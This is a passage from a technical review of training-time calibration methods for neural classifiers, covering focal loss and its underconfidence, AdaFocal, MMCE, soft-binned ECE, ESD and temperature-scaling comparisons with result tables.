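Mukhoti and colleagues used the gradient factor to choose $\gamma$ separately for each training example. They wanted larger updates than cross-entropy gives when $p$ is below about 0.25, and smaller ones above. The factor is close to 1 at $p = 0.2$ for $\gamma = 5$ and at $p = 0.25$ for $\gamma = 3$, which led them to this schedule:

- $\gamma = 5$ if $p$ is below 0.2
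- $\gamma = 3$ otherwise

The schedule differs from a fixed exponent of 3 only on examples where the model gives the true class less than 20% probability, and few training images are still below that threshold late in training. On the image tasks tested, the two versions ended within one point of each other in expected calibration error (ECE).

They also warned that exponents of 7 or more would make training fail, because the gradient almost vanishes while predictions are still ambiguous. However, Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, successfully trained ResNet-50 networks with $\gamma = 7$. Mean accuracy over five runs was 76.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.6% for cross-entropy, and a percentage point higher than cross-entropy on Tiny-ImageNet.

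### Calibration on source data

Mukhoti and colleagues compared the losses on eleven combinations of dataset and network. For the CIFAR datasets, they trained on 45,000 images, kept 5,000 for validation and tested on 10,000. They measured ECE with 15 bins and chose the temperature for each network that gave the lowest ECE on the validation data. The table shows six of the combinations, with label smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and focal loss on the schedule.

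| Task and network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Focal loss, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.5% | 3.4% | 7.8% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 19.1% | 4.4% | 11.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.4% | 1.4% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.3% | 5.5% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 17.9% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 6.9% | 2.2% |
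| SST film reviews, Tree-LSTM | 7.4% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 1.8% |

Without temperature scaling, focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in ten of the eleven combinations, but a lower ECE than temperature-scaled cross-entropy in only three. When each network was scaled with its own temperature, focal loss had the lower ECE in all eleven, though sometimes by less than a tenth of a point. With focal loss, test error fell on all four CIFAR-100 networks and rose by at most about half a point on all four CIFAR-10 networks.

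The exception was the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), where the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. ECE rose from 7.4% with cross-entropy to 9.2% with the schedule and 16.1% with a fixed exponent of 3. The best temperatures for the two focal networks were 0.7 and 0.5, both below 1, so focal loss had made them underconfident.

*AdaFocal* (Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley, 2022) later found the same failure on a larger scale. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an ECE of 2.9% with cross-entropy and 16.8% with the schedule, again because the model was underconfident. In *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025), focal loss gave worse calibration on the image set CIFAR-100-F than using no calibration method.

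### Why the best prediction is underconfident

Focal loss overshoots because it is not a proper loss. Komisarenko and Kull give the example of 100 training examples with identical features, 80 of them positive and 20 negative. The network can't tell them apart and must give all of them the same probability $q$ of being positive. The average focal loss is

$$-0.8\,(1-q)^\gamma\ln q \;-\; 0.2\,q^\gamma\ln(1-q)$$

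When the true probability of the positive class is 80%, cross-entropy ($\gamma = 0$) is lowest at a prediction of 80%. With $\gamma = 2$, predicting 80% gives an expected loss of 0.21, while the minimum of 0.13 lies near 63%. The minimum shifts because, at a predicted probability of $q = 0.8$, focal loss gives each positive example a weight of 0.04 and each negative example a weight of 0.64, so the negative examples influence the loss far more than their 20% share. The loss-minimizing prediction falls from 69% at $\gamma = 1$ to 59% at $\gamma = 3$ and 56% at $\gamma = 5$.

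Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026), in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy*, proved that this minimum always exists and is unique. For two classes, their bounds imply that the best log-odds under focal loss, $\ln(q/(1-q))$, are the true log-odds divided by a number between $\gamma$ and $\gamma+1$. In the example, the true log-odds are 1.39 and the best at $\gamma = 2$ are 0.52, so the divisor is 2.7. Since the log-odds equal the gap between the two logits, focal loss with unlimited data acts much like a temperature above 1.

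Trained networks reach this minimum when they can't memorise their data. Shah and colleagues trained a small network with $\gamma = 1$ to decide whether a handwritten digit was a 1, using only two coarse measurements of each image. These measurements divided the images into 16 groups, and the researchers used the share of 1s in each group as its true probability. The network's outputs stayed within 0.017 of the theoretical minimum.

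With more than two classes, focal loss can cause overconfidence as well as underconfidence. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that the prediction that minimises the expected focal loss ranks the classes in their true order, so the most probable class still comes first. They also proved that this prediction is underconfident whenever its top probability is above 50% and below 100%. It can be overconfident when there are many classes and no clear favourite. At $\gamma = 3$ this happens when the top predicted probability is below about 8%, unless all possible classes are equally likely.

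Shah and colleagues found that focal loss can also make very small probabilities even smaller when there are at least four classes. They proved that when this does not happen, the prediction that minimizes focal loss has at least as much entropy as the true distribution. The inequality of Mukhoti and colleagues does not guarantee this, but the proof by Shah and colleagues applies only to a network that reaches the minimum.

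### Recovering the true probabilities

The distortion is reversible. At the minimum, the product of a class's true probability and $g(q_k,\gamma)/q_k$ is the same for every class $k$. Charoenphakdee and colleagues therefore recover the true probabilities $\eta_k$ by dividing each prediction by its own gradient factor and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

$$\eta_k = \frac{q_k/g(q_k,\gamma)}{\sum_j q_j/g(q_j,\gamma)}$$

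For the prediction of 63% and 37% at $\gamma = 2$, the factors are about 0.36 and 0.85. Dividing each probability by its factor gives 1.75 and 0.44. These are in a ratio of four to one, the same as the original 80% and 20%. The correction has no parameter to fit and never changes the predicted class. *Calm Composite Losses* (Bao and Charoenphakdee, 2025) showed that similar transformations exist for several other improper losses.

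On synthetic data with known probabilities, the correction reduced the error of a focal-loss network almost to zero, while temperature scaling left a noticeable error. Results on real images were mixed. For a ResNet-110, the correction greatly improved calibration on SVHN, a large set of house-number photographs, but worsened it on CIFAR-10. The network had overfitted on CIFAR-10, and the resulting overconfidence had already offset much of the underconfidence caused by focal loss. The correction removed only the underconfidence, so the network became overconfident.

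Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the size of the network and the training set. The best exponent without the correction rose with the opportunity to overfit:

| Network | CIFAR-10 training data | Best γ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | full set | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | full set | 1 |
| ResNet-110 | full set | 2 |
| ResNet-110 | one tenth | 3 |

The smallest network was best calibrated with plain cross-entropy. Focal loss was also worse calibrated than cross-entropy on most of 30 other datasets, and the correction made their calibration about equal.

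### A confidence-raising layer

Komisarenko and Kull proved that focal loss equals a proper loss applied after a fixed map that raises confidence. This map is the correction of Charoenphakdee and colleagues. Training with focal loss is therefore the same as adding the map as a last layer, training with the proper loss, and removing the layer before use. The proper loss calibrates the layer's output to the training data, so the network's own output, before the map raises its confidence, is less confident.

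For two classes the map is nearly identical to temperature scaling with

$$\frac{1}{T} \approx 0.95\gamma + 0.85$$

At $\gamma = 3$ this gives a $T$ of 0.27, so if training pushes the layer's output to 99.9%, the network's own confidence is only about 87%. Focal loss can therefore leave a network less confident even on training labels that it fits almost perfectly. The slope of the relation falls to 0.64 with three classes and 0.47 with four. In both cases a single temperature also matches the map less closely, with errors of up to 8 percentage points at large exponents.

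On new data, overconfidence offsets the underconfidence that focal loss produces. A cross-entropy network typically needs a temperature of 2 to 2.5 on held-out data because it is less accurate there than on the training set. Komisarenko and Kull assume that a focal-loss network needs the same correction after its hidden layer. They put that layer's temperature at about 0.4 to 0.5 for the usual exponents, so under their assumption the product of the two temperatures is close to 1 and the network's raw output is already calibrated.

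This rough argument fits the failure on film reviews, where the cross-entropy network needed a temperature of only 1.8. Multiplying that by 0.27, the value for two classes at $\gamma = 3$, predicts a best temperature of 0.49 for the focal-loss network, close to the 0.5 that Mukhoti and colleagues found.

### An offset that does not follow the shift

Underconfidence on the training data offsets the fall in accuracy on new data. The amount of underconfidence depends largely on the exponent and the number of classes, while the fall in accuracy depends on the network, the training set and the test data. Nothing in the loss makes the two equal in size, and the underconfidence, like a fitted temperature, stays the same when the test distribution changes later.

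Suppose a cross-entropy network needs a temperature of 2.2 on source data and 4 on heavily blurred images. If focal training has the same effect as dividing the logits by 2.2, the network will be well calibrated on source data but will still need a further temperature of 4/2.2, or about 1.8, on the blurred images. The same is true of a cross-entropy network with a fitted temperature of 2.2. So if focal loss only shrank the logits, it would do no better under shift than temperature scaling. If it does do better on the shifted images where Roschewitz and colleagues tested the schedule, or on the unfamiliar inputs that Mukhoti and colleagues tried, the gain has to come from a change in what the network learns.

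Focal loss can overcorrect for overconfidence by a wide margin. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers for five rounds and tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions, keeping the temperature fitted at the start. After five rounds, the model trained with cross-entropy was overconfident by 4.9 points, and the one trained with focal loss was underconfident by 13.2 points. The focal-loss model's ECE was 14.7%, and refitting the temperature cut this to 9.4%, so most of the damage was a change in overall confidence that a single temperature could correct.

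### Updating the exponent during training

AdaFocal adjusts the exponent $\gamma$ based on measured calibration instead of keeping it fixed. Ghosh and colleagues had found that no single value suited all predictions of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. In the lowest-confidence bin, the network was overconfident at $\gamma = 3$ and better calibrated at 4 or 5. In the middle bin, 3 worked well and the higher values caused underconfidence.

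After each epoch, AdaFocal sorts the validation predictions into 15 bins of equal size and computes the mean confidence $C_b$ and accuracy $A_b$ of each bin $b$. It then updates the bin's exponent, which starts at 1:

$$\gamma_b \leftarrow \gamma_b\, e^{\lambda(C_b - A_b)}$$

During the next epoch, each training example uses the exponent of the bin into which the probability of its true class falls. With $\lambda = 1$, the value Ghosh and colleagues used, the exponent of a bin with 90% confidence and 80% accuracy rises from 2 to 2.21. If the gap stayed at 10 points for ten epochs, the exponent would reach 5.4. It falls once the bin becomes underconfident, and a cap of 20 stops it from exploding. The method relies on training and validation examples with similar confidence moving together, a pattern Ghosh and colleagues observed on several networks.

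When a bin's exponent drops below 0.2, AdaFocal switches that bin to the inverse focal loss, $-(1+p)^{|\gamma|}\ln p$, which gives more weight to confident examples and raises their confidence. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, call it surprising that researchers have reported better calibration from both focal and inverse focal loss, since the two weight examples in opposite ways. Both may help because focal loss corrects overconfidence and the inverse loss corrects underconfidence. On ImageNet, where even cross-entropy left the ResNet-50 underconfident, AdaFocal switched all bins but the top one to the inverse loss.

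*A Note on the Stability of the Focal Loss* (van Leeuwen, 2025) found that the gradient can become numerically unstable when the exponent $\gamma$ passes through values between 0 and 1. The gradient contains the factor $(1-p)^{\gamma-1}$, which in this range grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

Ghosh and colleagues report these ECE values for ResNet-50, averaged over five runs and measured with bins of equal size.

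| Training set | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | Focal schedule | AdaFocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.24% | 2.11% | 1.63% | 0.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.17% | 3.71% | 5.64% | 1.36% |
| ImageNet | 2.93% | 1.50% | 16.77% | 1.87% |

Temperature-scaled cross-entropy is the fairest comparison for AdaFocal, because both use validation labels. AdaFocal had the lower ECE in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and network, all except ResNet-50 on ImageNet. But its validation data come from the source distribution, so its exponents adapt to the gap between training and source test data, not to a later shift.

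Komisarenko and Kull could not reproduce AdaFocal's low calibration errors, although they followed the published settings and wrote to the method's developers. In their five runs on CIFAR-100, AdaFocal had an ECE of 2.96% after temperature scaling, close to cross-entropy's 3.01%, while focal loss with a fixed exponent of 3 reached 1.28%. On CIFAR-10, AdaFocal did worse than cross-entropy, with 1.80% against 1.03%. They suspect that their results differ from the published ones because of a small difference in the training setup, such as the exact amount of weight decay.

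## Maximum mean calibration error and other calibration penalties

Label smoothing and focal loss lower confidence by an amount that depends on their settings, whether or not the network is overconfident. Calibration penalties estimate the calibration error of each training batch and add it to the cross-entropy:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \cdot (\text{calibration error of the batch})$$

In principle, a calibration penalty lowers confidence on an overconfident batch, raises it on an underconfident one and leaves it unchanged on a calibrated one. ECE itself is the obvious choice of penalty, but it is hard to use.

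### Why gradient descent struggles with ECE

Gradient descent works best on a loss that changes smoothly with the predictions, but ECE can jump when they change slightly. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always 1. A model that gives both a 50% probability of label 1 is perfectly calibrated. If the probabilities move to 49.9% for the first input and 50.1% for the second, the exact ECE jumps from zero to 49.9%, because each prediction is now compared with its own input's label. The binned ECE stays at zero if the number of equal-width bins is odd, since both predictions are still in the middle bin. With an even number of bins, a boundary at 50% separates them and the binned ECE is also 49.9%.

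Most of the ECE formula also has no useful gradient. A small change in the weights usually leaves a bin's accuracy unchanged, because accuracy depends on a count of correct predictions, and a prediction stays in the same bin until its confidence crosses a boundary. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, therefore describe ECE as untrainable. However, each bin's mean confidence does respond to the weights, and this partial gradient can be enough to reduce ECE. Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023), in *ESD*, added plain ECE to the loss on CIFAR-100, which cut the test ECE from 22.4% to 14.6% with batches of 512 images, but only to 21.0% with batches of 128. They suspect that ECE estimates from small batches are too biased to guide training.

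### Maximum mean calibration error

Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*, replaced the bins with a kernel, a function that measures how close two confidences are. Their Laplace kernel is 1 for equal confidences and falls towards zero as they move apart:

$$k(r, r') = e^{-|r-r'|/0.4}$$

Let $r_i$ be the confidence of prediction $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) of a batch of $m$ predictions is the square root of

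$$\text{MMCE}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-r_i)(c_j-r_j)\,k(r_i,r_j)$$

The gap $c_i - r_i$ is positive for correct predictions and negative for wrong ones. A pair of gaps with opposite signs reduces the total, most strongly when the two confidences are close. If a batch has five predictions at 80% confidence and four are correct, the gap is 0.2 for each correct prediction and −0.8 for the wrong one. The gaps sum to zero, so the MMCE is zero.

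In a batch of three predictions, A is correct at 90% confidence, B is wrong at 80% and C is correct at 50%. Their gaps are 0.1, −0.8 and 0.5. The last column counts each mixed pair twice, once in each order.

| Pair | Product of gaps | Kernel | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with A | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 |
| B with B | 0.64 | 1 | 0.640 |
| C with C | 0.25 | 1 | 0.250 |
| A with B | −0.08 | 0.779 | −0.125 |
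| A with C | 0.05 | 0.368 | 0.037 |
| B with C | −0.40 | 0.472 | −0.378 |

The contributions add up to 0.434. Dividing by nine and taking the square root gives an MMCE of 0.22. Lowering B's confidence to 60% reduces the MMCE continuously to 0.12.

The choice of predicted class is still a discrete step, so Kumar and colleagues pass the gradient through the confidences only. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) suggests replacing the hard maximum with a smoothed one, which might give more accurate gradients. With batches of mostly 128 examples, comparing all pairs takes little compute, and MMCE lengthened training by at most 10%.

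Networks make fewer mistakes on training data than on test data, so wrong predictions are scarce in a training batch. Kumar and colleagues got better results by giving the correct and the wrong predictions equal total weight. For $n$ correct and $w$ wrong predictions, the reweighted penalty is the square root of

$$\sum_{\substack{i,j\\ \text{wrong}}}\frac{r_i r_j k(r_i,r_j)}{w^2} + \sum_{\substack{i,j\\ \text{correct}}}\frac{(1-r_i)(1-r_j)k(r_i,r_j)}{n^2} - 2\sum_{\substack{i\ \text{correct}\\ j\ \text{wrong}}}\frac{(1-r_i)r_j k(r_i,r_j)}{nw}$$

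In the batch of three, B now has as much weight as A and C together, and the penalty is 0.68.

Reweighting also makes the penalty measure calibration as if half the predictions were wrong. If every prediction in a batch has the same confidence $r$, the formula reduces to $|2r-1|$, which is zero at 50% confidence, whatever the accuracy. The five predictions at 80%, which were perfectly calibrated, get a penalty of 0.6. The reweighted penalty therefore pushes confidence down even on a calibrated batch, as label smoothing does.

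### Laplace and Gaussian kernels

Kumar and colleagues proved that with a universal kernel, one that can approximate any continuous function of confidence, the unweighted MMCE is zero only when calibration is perfect. Estimates from $m$ samples approach the true value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{m}$, and with the Laplace kernel the true MMCE never exceeds the true ECE.

The Gaussian kernel is also universal, so this theorem gives no reason to prefer either kernel. To study how measures behave when calibration is imperfect, Błasiok and colleagues define the true distance from calibration as the smallest average change in the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. They call a measure consistent if powers of this distance bound it from above and below, so that one is small whenever the other is. Of the two kernels, only the Laplace gives a consistent measure. ECE is inconsistent, since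 changing the predictions by 0.1 points in the two-input example raised it to 49.9%.

Three equally large groups of predictions show the difference.

| Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 66% | 76% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 74% | 84% |

The average accuracy is 70%, so changing every confidence to 70% would calibrate the model and move the confidences by 2.7 points on average. The ECE is 13.3% if each group has its own bin. The MMCE is 2.1% with the Laplace kernel but only 0.1% with a Gaussian kernel of the same width, $e^{-(r-r')^2/0.4^2}$. The Gaussian kernel is flat at its peak, so it treats the three confidences as nearly identical and their errors nearly cancel. A network trained with it could keep such errors with almost no penalty.

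Later work extended the kernel approach. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) showed that MMCE is a special case of a kernel measure that covers the probabilities of all classes. Marx, Zalouk and Ermon (2023), in *Calibration by Distribution Matching*, introduced trainable kernel penalties for regression and classification. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) used a conditional kernel calibration error to compare models.

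### When the network fits its training set

This theory doesn't help if the penalty measures calibration on data the network has memorised. Suppose a network classifies every training image correctly with 99.9% confidence. Every gap is 0.001, so the MMCE is 0.001 and there is almost nothing to correct. Because all the gaps are positive, the penalty pushes confidence up, as cross-entropy does. Reweighting can't help, because there are no wrong predictions to reweight. Yet on test images the same network may be right only 77% of the time at 95% confidence. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that MMCE cannot prevent overfitting at 100% training accuracy.

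The focal loss comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues fits this account. Their ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 17.5% with cross-entropy, 15.3% with MMCE and 4.5% with focal loss, so MMCE removed only about an eighth of the calibration error.

Kumar and colleagues had reported larger gains, mostly with the reweighted version. The table gives their ECE values with 20 bins.

| Task and network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | MMCE, unweighted | MMCE, reweighted |
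|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 0.9% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 15.0% | 2.5% | 10.4% | 8.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 16.5% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 6.5% |
| IMDB film reviews, attention network | 4.9% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Human activity, LSTM | 7.6% | 3.8% | 5.5% | 5.9% |

In three of the five rows, most of the gain came from reweighting, so the gain may come more from a general push towards lower confidence than from measured calibration. Temperature-scaled cross-entropy had a lower ECE than reweighted MMCE in seven of the ten combinations where Kumar and colleagues tried scaling. They report that scaling made the newsgroup network underconfident. Mukhoti and colleagues got an ECE of 2.4% with scaling on the same dataset, so a badly fitted temperature may explain the 15.8%.

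One result suggests that MMCE can do more than shrink the logits. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling and MMCE gave almost the same ECE, 1.2% and 1.1%. But 40% of test predictions had confidence above 99% with temperature scaling, compared with 72% with MMCE, and more than 99.5% of those predictions were correct in both cases. A user who accepts only near-certain predictions would therefore get many more from the MMCE network.

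Karandikar and colleagues addressed the memorisation problem with interleaved training, which splits the training set in two. Cross-entropy uses one part and the calibration penalty uses the other, where the network still makes mistakes. Yoon and colleagues reserved 10% of the training data for the penalty and used the unweighted MMCE. The ECE of a ResNet-34 fell from 23.8% to 13.9% on CIFAR-100, a much larger proportional drop than in the comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues, but only from 5.5% to 4.9% on CIFAR-10. The network may gradually adapt to the reserved images too, because the penalty uses their labels in every epoch.

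### Soft-binned ECE

Karandikar and colleagues kept the bins but removed their hard edges. Their soft-binned ECE takes four steps:

1. Give each prediction a share in every one of $M$ bins. The share of bin $j$, with centre $\xi_j$, is the softmax over bins of $-(r_i-\xi_j)^2/T$.
2. Compute each bin's accuracy $A_j$ as an average weighted by these shares.
3. For every prediction and bin, take the difference $|A_j - r_i|$, raise it to a power $p$ and weight it by the share.
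4. Sum over the bins, average over the predictions and take the $p$-th root.

With ten bins and $T = 0.01$, a prediction with 78% confidence belongs 52% to the bin centred on 75%, 35% to the one centred on 85% and 10% to the one centred on 65%. At $T = 0.0001$ it belongs almost entirely to the 75% bin, as with ordinary binning. The shares change smoothly with confidence, so the gradient accounts for predictions moving between bins, but $T$ needs tuning.

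### Accuracy versus uncertainty

A penalty can also reward a network for being certain when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong, without comparing confidence to accuracy at each level. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, designed one for networks that learn a distribution over their weights:

1. Measure the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy $u$.
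2. Call a prediction certain if $u$ is at or below a threshold, and uncertain otherwise. The threshold is the midpoint between the mean entropies of correct and wrong predictions in the first few epochs, when the penalty is switched off.
3. Sort the batch into accurate and certain (AC), accurate and uncertain (AU), inaccurate and certain (IC), and inaccurate and uncertain (IU).
4. Replace the four counts with sums that have a gradient, and add this penalty to the loss:

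$$\log\left(1 + \frac{n_{AU}+n_{IC}}{n_{AC}+n_{IU}}\right)$$

The smooth sums caused a problem in ordinary networks. A wrong but certain prediction adds $(1-r)(1-\tanh u)$ to $n_{IC}$, which the penalty is meant to reduce. Suppose a ten-class network makes a wrong prediction at 90% confidence, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes, and this counts as certain. The prediction adds 0.050. At 99% confidence it would add only 0.009, so the penalty encourages higher confidence in the wrong class. Karandikar and colleagues found that the penalty produced poorly calibrated networks and that blocking the gradient through $r$ fixed this.

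Their soft version drops $r$ from the sums and replaces the hard threshold with a smooth curve, so that a prediction can count as partly certain. Without the factor $1-r$, the contribution correctly rises from 0.50 to 0.92 when a prediction moves from 90% to 99%.

Karandikar and colleagues compared the penalties using a version of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging, which gives higher values than the usual one. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy had an error of 9.1% alone, 5.4% after temperature scaling, and 4.8% with MMCE added. Focal loss had an error of 4.7% alone, 2.3% with soft-binned ECE, and 1.6% with the soft accuracy-versus-uncertainty penalty. On ImageNet, where they added every penalty to cross-entropy, the soft accuracy-versus-uncertainty penalty gave 2.3% and temperature scaling 2.2%. Both soft penalties also gave better calibration than cross-entropy on corrupted images.

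### Expected squared difference

Yoon and colleagues wanted a penalty without a kernel width, bins or thresholds. Their expected squared difference (ESD) uses the fact that, in a calibrated model, the gaps of all predictions up to any confidence level average zero. For a batch of $N$ predictions:

1. Pick a prediction $i$. For each other prediction $j$, let $g_{ij}$ be its gap $c_j - r_j$ if its confidence is no higher than $r_i$, and zero otherwise.
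2. Compute the mean $\bar g_i$ and the sample variance $S_i^2$ of these $N-1$ numbers.
3. Take $\bar g_i^2 - S_i^2/(N-1)$. The subtraction removes the upward bias that comes from squaring a noisy average.
4. Repeat for every $i$ and average the results.

The estimate is correct on average at any batch size, though it can be negative on a small batch, as it is for the three predictions A, B and C (−0.13). On CIFAR-10, ESD gave an ECE of 3.1% with batches of 512 and 3.9% with batches of 64, a difference within the variation between runs.

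The next table compares the penalties under interleaved training, with means over five runs. SNLI and ANLI are datasets of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Task and network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | MMCE | Soft-binned ECE | ESD | ESD, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
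| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 23.8% | 5.7% | 13.9% | 14.7% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, ResNet-18 | 10.3% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 4.3% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| SNLI, BERT | 4.2% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| ANLI, RoBERTa | 35.9% | 4.2% | 31.2% | 33.9% | 28.8% | 3.5% |

ESD has the lowest ECE of the three penalties in every row, although its lead over MMCE on CIFAR-100 is smaller than the variation between runs. It lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On ANLI, where the model was right less than half the time, none of the three penalties removed most of the overconfidence, but temperature scaling with a single temperature did. After scaling, ESD's advantage over cross-entropy shrinks to 0.3 to 0.9 points. ESD still has one setting to tune, the weight $\lambda$, for which Yoon and colleagues tried 14 values.

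### Penalties over several distributions

Interleaved training provides images that the network has not been fitted to with cross-entropy, but they still come from the source distribution. Penalising miscalibration on several distributions could train a network to stay calibrated when the distribution changes. In *On Calibration and Out-of-Domain Generalization* (2021), Wald and colleagues penalise miscalibration separately in each training domain.

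Suppose a network reads X-rays from two hospitals, always with 80% confidence, and is right 90% of the time at one and 70% at the other. If both supply equally many images, its predictions look perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, and an ordinary calibration penalty is zero. Penalties computed separately for each hospital reflect an error of 10 percentage points at both. No single temperature can correct both errors, because confidence needs to rise at one hospital and fall at the other. The network has to learn features that indicate when it is less accurate, or rely on ones that work equally well at both hospitals. Whether its calibration carries over to a third hospital depends on how much that hospital resembles the first two.

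Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second, small network to reject inputs on which its confidence is unreliable. This selector receives the classifier's confidence and several scores for how unusual the input is, such as its distance from the nearest training examples. It returns an acceptance score $g(x)$ between 0 and 1. Its loss adapts MMCE:

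$$\left(\frac{\lambda_1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-r_i)^2(c_j-r_j)^2\,g(x_i)\,g(x_j)\,k(r_i,r_j)\right)^{1/2} - \frac{\lambda_2}{N}\sum_i \log g(x_i)$$

The first term penalises accepting predictions whose confidence is far from the outcome. The second prevents the selector from rejecting everything.

To prepare the selector for shift, each training step on images works as follows:

1. Draw 32 random combinations of image changes, such as rotation, shearing and altered contrast, and apply each to its own batch of 1,024 images.
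2. Run the fixed classifier on all batches.
3. Find the four batches on which the accepted predictions are worst calibrated.
4. Update the selector on those four.

A threshold on $g$ then sets the share of inputs to accept. In the experiments, Fisch and colleagues chose the threshold using the test images without their labels, so the method had some access to the shifted data.

The researchers tested the selector on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, using corruptions that were absent from its training and classifiers already temperature-scaled on clean images. They also tested it on predicting lung cancer within six years of a CT scan. For this task, they simulated shift by varying the mix of 33 hospitals among 6,282 training scans, and tested on 1,337 scans from a different hospital. Averaged over acceptance rates from 5% upwards, the calibration error of accepted predictions was 18–25% lower than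 with standard methods such as accepting the most confident predictions. A selector trained only on clean images also reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C, but by much less.

Squaring the gaps makes the loss an imperfect measure of calibration, because overconfidence and underconfidence can no longer cancel. Perfectly calibrated predictions have an average squared gap of 0.16 at 80% confidence and 0.01 at 99%, so the loss favours accepting confident predictions even when less confident ones are just as well calibrated. This bias did not dominate in the lung cancer task, where the trained selector accepted a range of risks much closer to that of all patients than selection by confidence did. Accepting the most confident predictions mostly kept patients at low risk and rejected a disproportionate number of those who later developed cancer.

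## Penalty strength and temperature scaling

A fair comparison between a penalised network and a cross-entropy network requires a separate temperature for each. Otherwise, the penalty may appear to improve calibration when it only lowers confidence everywhere. Studies that have made this comparison on source data have reached conflicting conclusions about whether the penalty still helps.

### ECE as confidence minus accuracy

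If a network is overconfident in every bin, all the gaps in the expected calibration error (ECE) have the same sign and the absolute values make no difference:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

If a network is underconfident in every bin, ECE equals accuracy minus mean confidence, because averaging the bins weighted by size gives the average over all predictions. If some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, ECE is larger than the difference between accuracy and mean confidence.

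Suppose a cross-entropy network and a penalised one are equally accurate, and each is either overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin.

| Data | Accuracy | Cross-entropy confidence | Gap | Penalised confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 94% | 98% | +4 | 92% | −2 |
| Shifted | 80% | 95% | +15 | 87% | +7 |

The penalised network's ECE is 2 points lower than the unpenalised network's on source data and 8 points lower on shifted data. The larger lead overstates how much the penalty improved robustness, because 6 of the 8 points come from confidence that was already lower before the shift. The other 2 come from a larger fall in confidence under shift, of 5 points instead of 3.

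Temperature scaling can produce even this larger fall in confidence. In a two-class task where every prediction has the average confidence, dividing the cross-entropy network's logits by 1.6 lowers its confidence to 92% on source data and 86% on shifted data, almost the same as the penalised network. If each network instead gets the temperature that brings its source confidence to 94%, the penalised network loses its lead on shifted data, where its gap is 9.5 points and the cross-entropy network's is 8.9.

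### Results before and after scaling

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, made this kind of comparison on source data. They trained 32-layer residual networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a convolutional text network on 20 Newsgroups. They tested label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the logits. For each loss they tried up to five penalty strengths and kept the one with the lowest ECE on the test set. The table gives mean ECE over five runs, before and after temperature scaling.

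| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03% → 0.72% | 1.84% → 1.35% | 1.85% → 1.22% | 1.01% → 0.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43% → 0.95% | 2.72% → 2.54% | 2.93% → 2.71% | 3.00% → 1.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53% → 1.35% | 2.27% → 1.37% | 8.07% → 3.92% | 2.34% → 2.14% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82% → 3.11% | 5.85% → 5.22% | 13.31% → 2.71% | 3.82% → 3.77% |

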